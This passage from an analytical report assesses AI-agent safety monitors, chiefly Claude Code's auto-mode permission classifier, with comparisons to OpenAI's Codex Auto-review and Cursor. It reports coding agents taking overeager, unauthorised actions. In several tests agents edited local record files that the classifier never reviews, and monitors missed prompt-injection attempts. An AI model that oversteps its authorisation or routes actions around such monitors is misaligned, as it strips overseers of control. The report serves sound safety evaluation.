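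5. **Compare with simple rules.** Useful ones are never stepping in, always using the backup, and stepping in at random as often as the monitor does.
6. **Repeat the pilot for a new agent or backup.** Jain and Vedam tested a rule that restarted a coding agent after 16 calls to the model. It gained 2.3 points with the model used to choose the rule and lost 42.3 with another.

The second unmonitored run in step 2 keeps the designer from mistaking chance differences between runs for effects of the monitor. Suppose an agent solves every task with probability one half, and the monitor never steps in. Two runs of the same task will disagree half of the time, so the designer will measure $r = 0.5$ and $d = 0.5$. The formula correctly gives a net effect of zero for these tasks, but putting the same rates into it for harder tasks with $p = 0.8$ would predict a gain of 30 points from a monitor that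 does nothing. Some of the recoveries and disruptions in the ALFWorld pilot may be chance differences. Li and colleagues checked for this by subtracting the change that rerunning alone produced, and VoS remained the best method in 10 of the 12 settings.

A small pilot can detect a large loss but can't confirm a modest gain. If changes are as frequent as they appear to have been for MiniMax, a pilot needs about 40 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 26-point loss, and about 600 for the same chance of detecting a 4.7-point gain like the one in the ALFWorld pilot. Jain and Vedam had the same difficulty. With five attempts per task, they could not determine statistically whether restarting or continuing was better in any of 103 comparisons.

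Rare harms need a different test, because several hundred ordinary tasks may not include any. The designer can measure how often the monitor and its backup prevent damage in staged dangerous situations and how often they disrupt ordinary work, then combine these rates with an estimate of how often the danger arises. Suppose one task in 1,000 would cause serious damage, and the monitor and its backup prevent 80% of these cases but disrupt 2% of ordinary tasks. In 100,000 tasks, they prevent 80 cases of damage and disrupt about 2,000 tasks. The monitor is worth using if one case of damage is at least 25 times as bad as one disrupted task.

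## A worked assessment: the permission classifier in Claude Code

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the coding agent's riskier actions in the user's place. Anthropic and two groups of academic researchers have published enough figures for outsiders to assess this monitor, although most of the figures come from Anthropic, which sells it.

### Which actions the classifier reviews

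Anthropic described the design in March 2026. Claude Code sorts actions into three groups:

- Reading and searching files goes ahead without review, as does any command that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule. Claude Code suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let almost anything past the classifier.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
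- The classifier reviews everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

The classifier is itself a language model. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, and Anthropic's current documentation lists Sonnet 5 as the default. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision, or the output of tools, because that might contain planted instructions. So if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a query or made it up.

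Each review has up to two stages. The first is instructed to err on the side of blocking and answers yes or no in a single token. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same input, reasons about it and makes the final decision. Because the second stage runs only on flagged actions, it can remove false alarms or add misses, but it can't add false alarms or catch dangerous actions that the first stage allowed.

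The backup policy is a retry. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In March, a run with no user present ended at that point. According to the current documentation, such a run continues without the blocked action.

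### What the second stage costs

Anthropic tested each stage on three sets of actions in March.

| Test | Actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an *overeager* action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find.

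The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms but also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. Over 200 harmless calls, the first stage alone would raise 17 false alarms on average, and both stages together would raise 0.8.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how common dangerous calls are and how bad each kind of error is. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 780 false alarms for each miss it adds. By the threshold formula, it is worth having unless a miss is more than 780 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm wastes 30 seconds, the break-even point is a miss that takes six and a half hours to repair. Losing a production database could easily be worse than that. But sending all of the first stage's alarms to a person would interrupt them 17 times in 200 calls, and people who get that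 many prompts tend to stop reading them.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier would treat this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. More examples of destructive commands would not correct this error, because the classifier already identifies the commands as destructive. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

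Under the rule in the current documentation, a user's message counts as consent only if it names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" doesn't authorize a force-push unless the message also names the branch. The March figures come from an earlier version of the classifier, so they don't measure how well the current version applies this rule.

### From error rates to expected errors

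A 17% miss rate on 52 actions means nine misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of misses out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. Anthropic would need about 220 such actions to narrow the interval to five percentage points on either side.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier reads, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new actions. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no harmful actions that everyone missed.

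Small samples are just as uncertain when a monitor makes no mistakes. If it blocks all $n$ dangerous actions in a test, the lower end of the 95% interval for its true block rate is

$$0.025^{1/n}.$$

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which tested a different permission gate, puts the lower bound on the true rate at 85% for a score of 23 out of 23 and at 40% for 4 out of 4. Showing a block rate of at least 99% requires testing about 370 dangerous actions without a miss.

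A user also needs to know how many of the monitor's blocks are correct. If a share $\pi$ of calls is dangerous, the miss rate is $m$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of correct blocks is

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}.$$

The table applies this to 100,000 calls, with $m = 0.17$ and $f = 0.004$, assuming both rates hold for the calls the classifier reviews. The frequencies of danger are guesses.

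| Dangerous calls | Rightly blocked | Missed | False alarms | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

In the middle row, five out of six blocks are mistakes, even though the false-alarm rate is under half a percent. Uncertainty about the miss rate hardly affects this, since 15% to 19% of blocks are correct for any miss rate between 9% and 30%. The share of correct blocks depends far more on how often actions are dangerous, which Anthropic's figures don't include.

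For a session of 200 harmless calls with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.996^{200} \approx 55\%.$$

Real use suggests a lower figure, at least for some users. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that about 10% of session transcripts at the payroll company Gusto contained a block, whether right or wrong. If errors were independent, false alarms alone would produce a block in 10% of sessions with only 26 reviewed calls each. Gusto's sessions may be short, or its false alarms may cluster in a few sessions where the agent repeatedly needs to do something the classifier blocks.

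If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent retrying the same dangerous action would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time. A later test of the classifier found that its errors are neither fully independent nor identical from one attempt to the next.

### Miss rates from 6% to 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the highest published miss rate in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In April, they gave Claude Code 128 simulated maintenance tasks with ambiguous instructions, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" on a system where some jobs belonged to other people. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks in November on newer versions of three coding agents for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. The table compares their results for Claude Code with Anthropic's.

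| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or unauthorised actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks, March | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, August | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions, March | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, November | 24 | 54% |
| Ambiguous tasks, April, reviewed actions only | 91 | 70% |
| Ambiguous tasks, April, all actions | 142 | 81% |

The 81% miss rate is 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, and 51 of those 115 never reached the classifier. The simulated systems kept their records in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the records directly. Claude Code allows such edits without review, so a better classifier would not have prevented these misses. The gap is probably smaller at companies where deleting a line from a local file doesn't delete anything else, but many companies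 do control their servers through files like these.

The other 64 misses were unauthorised actions that the classifier reviewed and allowed, out of 91 that it reviewed. It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it reviewed. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%, a gain of about four tasks. A language model labelled the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 out of 50.

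Yang and colleagues counted only actions that reached the classifier, so their 54% is comparable with the 70%, not the 81%. With 24 actions, the interval runs from about 35% to 72%, which is too wide to establish an improvement. The classifier blocked 46% of the unauthorised actions and 37% of the authorised ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. It was also inconsistent, missing 13 of the 24 actions the first time, then 10 and 16 when the researchers submitted the same actions twice more.

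They also found a reason for the high miss rates. Across the three agents, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that neither the user's request nor any tool output had stated. For example, the user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying whose, when the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. A human reviewer with the same information would have had to guess or ask.

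The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying which environment, owner and component the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code's misses on the same 24 actions fell from 16 to 2, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. When all three agents repeated the tasks with these sentences, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. The researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct, unlike many instructions from busy users. Even so, stating the scope helped far more than using a stronger model as the classifier.

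With the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the classifier, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. This result was misleading because Opus had refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. A comparison based only on misses would have favoured Opus despite the rise in false alarms, from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 authorised actions.

Anthropic also tested the classifier on deliberate attacks by hiring the safety company Apollo Research to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The 7% figure covers some attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic to guide the changes. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the miss rate on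 these attacks also started at 12%, it fell to about 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to new attacks.

### Comparison with human approval

The main argument for auto mode is that the people it replaces are poor monitors. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August announcement. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

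A controlled study provides better evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

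Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them. Asking typical users to approve everything the classifier lets through would therefore add many prompts but little safety.

The study probably makes auto mode look better than it is in some respects. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with no code of their own to protect, and might have been more careful at work. A clearly dangerous command is also easier for the classifier to catch than an overeager action that resembles what the user asked for. The study doesn't give a false alarm rate either, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These problems probably don't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but the gap could be much smaller for an expert who reads each command.

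Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June. Among those its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses auto mode and for what. It also depends on a language model's grading of the harm.

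A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so for many users the alternative to the monitor is no review at all. A monitor that misses 30% of dangerous actions still prevents a lot of harm compared with that.

Auto mode also changes how much people use the agent. In the study, the testers let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did. If auto mode led a user to run eight times as many commands, with the same share of dangerous ones, about as many dangerous commands would get through as before. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. That doesn't mean it runs nine times as many commands, but some users leave agents running overnight. A company should therefore track harmful actions per week as well as per command.

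### Figures from OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar monitor called Auto-review. It reviews only actions that would leave the *sandbox*, the restricted area where Codex normally works. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on internal use, in which 720 of 10,000 actions need review and Auto-review refuses 7. Codex finds a safer alternative in 4 of those 7 cases and asks the user in the other 3.

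OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1% of the actions it reviewed and caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager ones. Its miss rate of 9.7% is hard to compare with Anthropic's 17% because OpenAI's test cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. The false-alarm rates are also hard to compare. OpenAI's refusals are 0.9% of reviewed actions but only 0.07% of all actions, and Anthropic's 0.4% could mean different things depending on which calls Anthropic counted. The classifier in Cursor, another coding tool, blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, while only about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once, according to Cursor. These rates depend heavily on how many routine actions each product sends for review.

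Yang and colleagues tested Codex and Claude Code on the same tasks. Codex's monitor missed 78 of 84 unauthorised actions (93%) but blocked only 10% of authorised ones, so it was more permissive than Claude Code's. Unauthorised changes remained at the end of 54 of the 128 tasks with Codex and 13 with Claude Code. Much of that difference comes from the agents, since Codex's agent proposed more than three times as many unauthorised actions as Claude Code's.

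When Claude Code's classifier missed an unauthorised action in Anthropic's tests, it had typically inferred consent that the user hadn't given. Codex's monitor also made a different mistake. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, usually because it rated the potential damage as small or reversible.

Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison with Codex on prompt injection, where hostile text in a web page or file tries to redirect the agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no monitor, so the result for auto mode is evidence about the models and provides little evidence about the classifier. The Codex result is more informative about monitoring,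 because 19.03% of attacks succeeded without Auto-review. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review before Anthropic published these figures.

### Where auto mode is good enough

The evidence supports using auto mode for work that is easy to undo, especially by people who would otherwise click through prompts or switch them off, but it doesn't support relying on the classifier alone where one mistake could be disastrous. The classifier could miss as many as 30% of real overeager actions, and it missed an even larger share when the user hadn't said what the agent was allowed to touch. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

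Some users already work this way. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode and checks each action himself when working on production infrastructure. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use fixed rules to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletion.

A fixed deny rule is more dependable than an instruction in the conversation. The classifier treats "don't push" as a reason to block, but it finds that instruction by rereading the conversation at every check. If Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message, the restriction can disappear with it. Anthropic's documentation therefore recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee. Anthropic also points out that any probabilistic defence has a miss rate above zero, and puts much of its engineering effort into limiting what the agent can reach.

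### A checklist for judging any monitor

1. List every way the agent could cause the harm, including indirect ones such as editing a file that controls another system. Find out which of them the monitor reviews, and count the rest as misses.
2. Give a careful person the same information that the monitor gets. If that person can't tell which actions are allowed, supply the missing rule or have the monitor ask.
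3. Ask for the number of dangerous actions behind the miss rate, and calculate the interval. Find out where the actions came from and whether the developer used them for tuning.
4. Get the false-alarm rate for the same version and settings as the miss rate. Check whether it counts all actions or only reviewed ones, and convert it to a rate per session.
5. Guess how often danger occurs in the intended use, then try a tenth and ten times that figure. For each, calculate the misses per month and the share of blocks that are correct.
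6. Look for the worst result on any kind of task, customer or input, with a coverage audit if the developer hasn't published one.
7. Compare the threshold with the costs of a miss and a false alarm to the people who will bear them.
8. Follow what happens after a block. Count how many retries the agent gets, and test whether stepping in leads to better outcomes than leaving the agent alone.
9. Compare the monitor with what it would actually replace, which may be a careful expert, a tired user or nothing. Allow for people running the agent more once the monitor is on.
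10. Write down which version of the agent, the monitor and its rules each figure describes, and repeat the tests when any of them changes.
11. Name the harms that would be unacceptable even once, and prevent them with fixed rules or by removing the agent's access.
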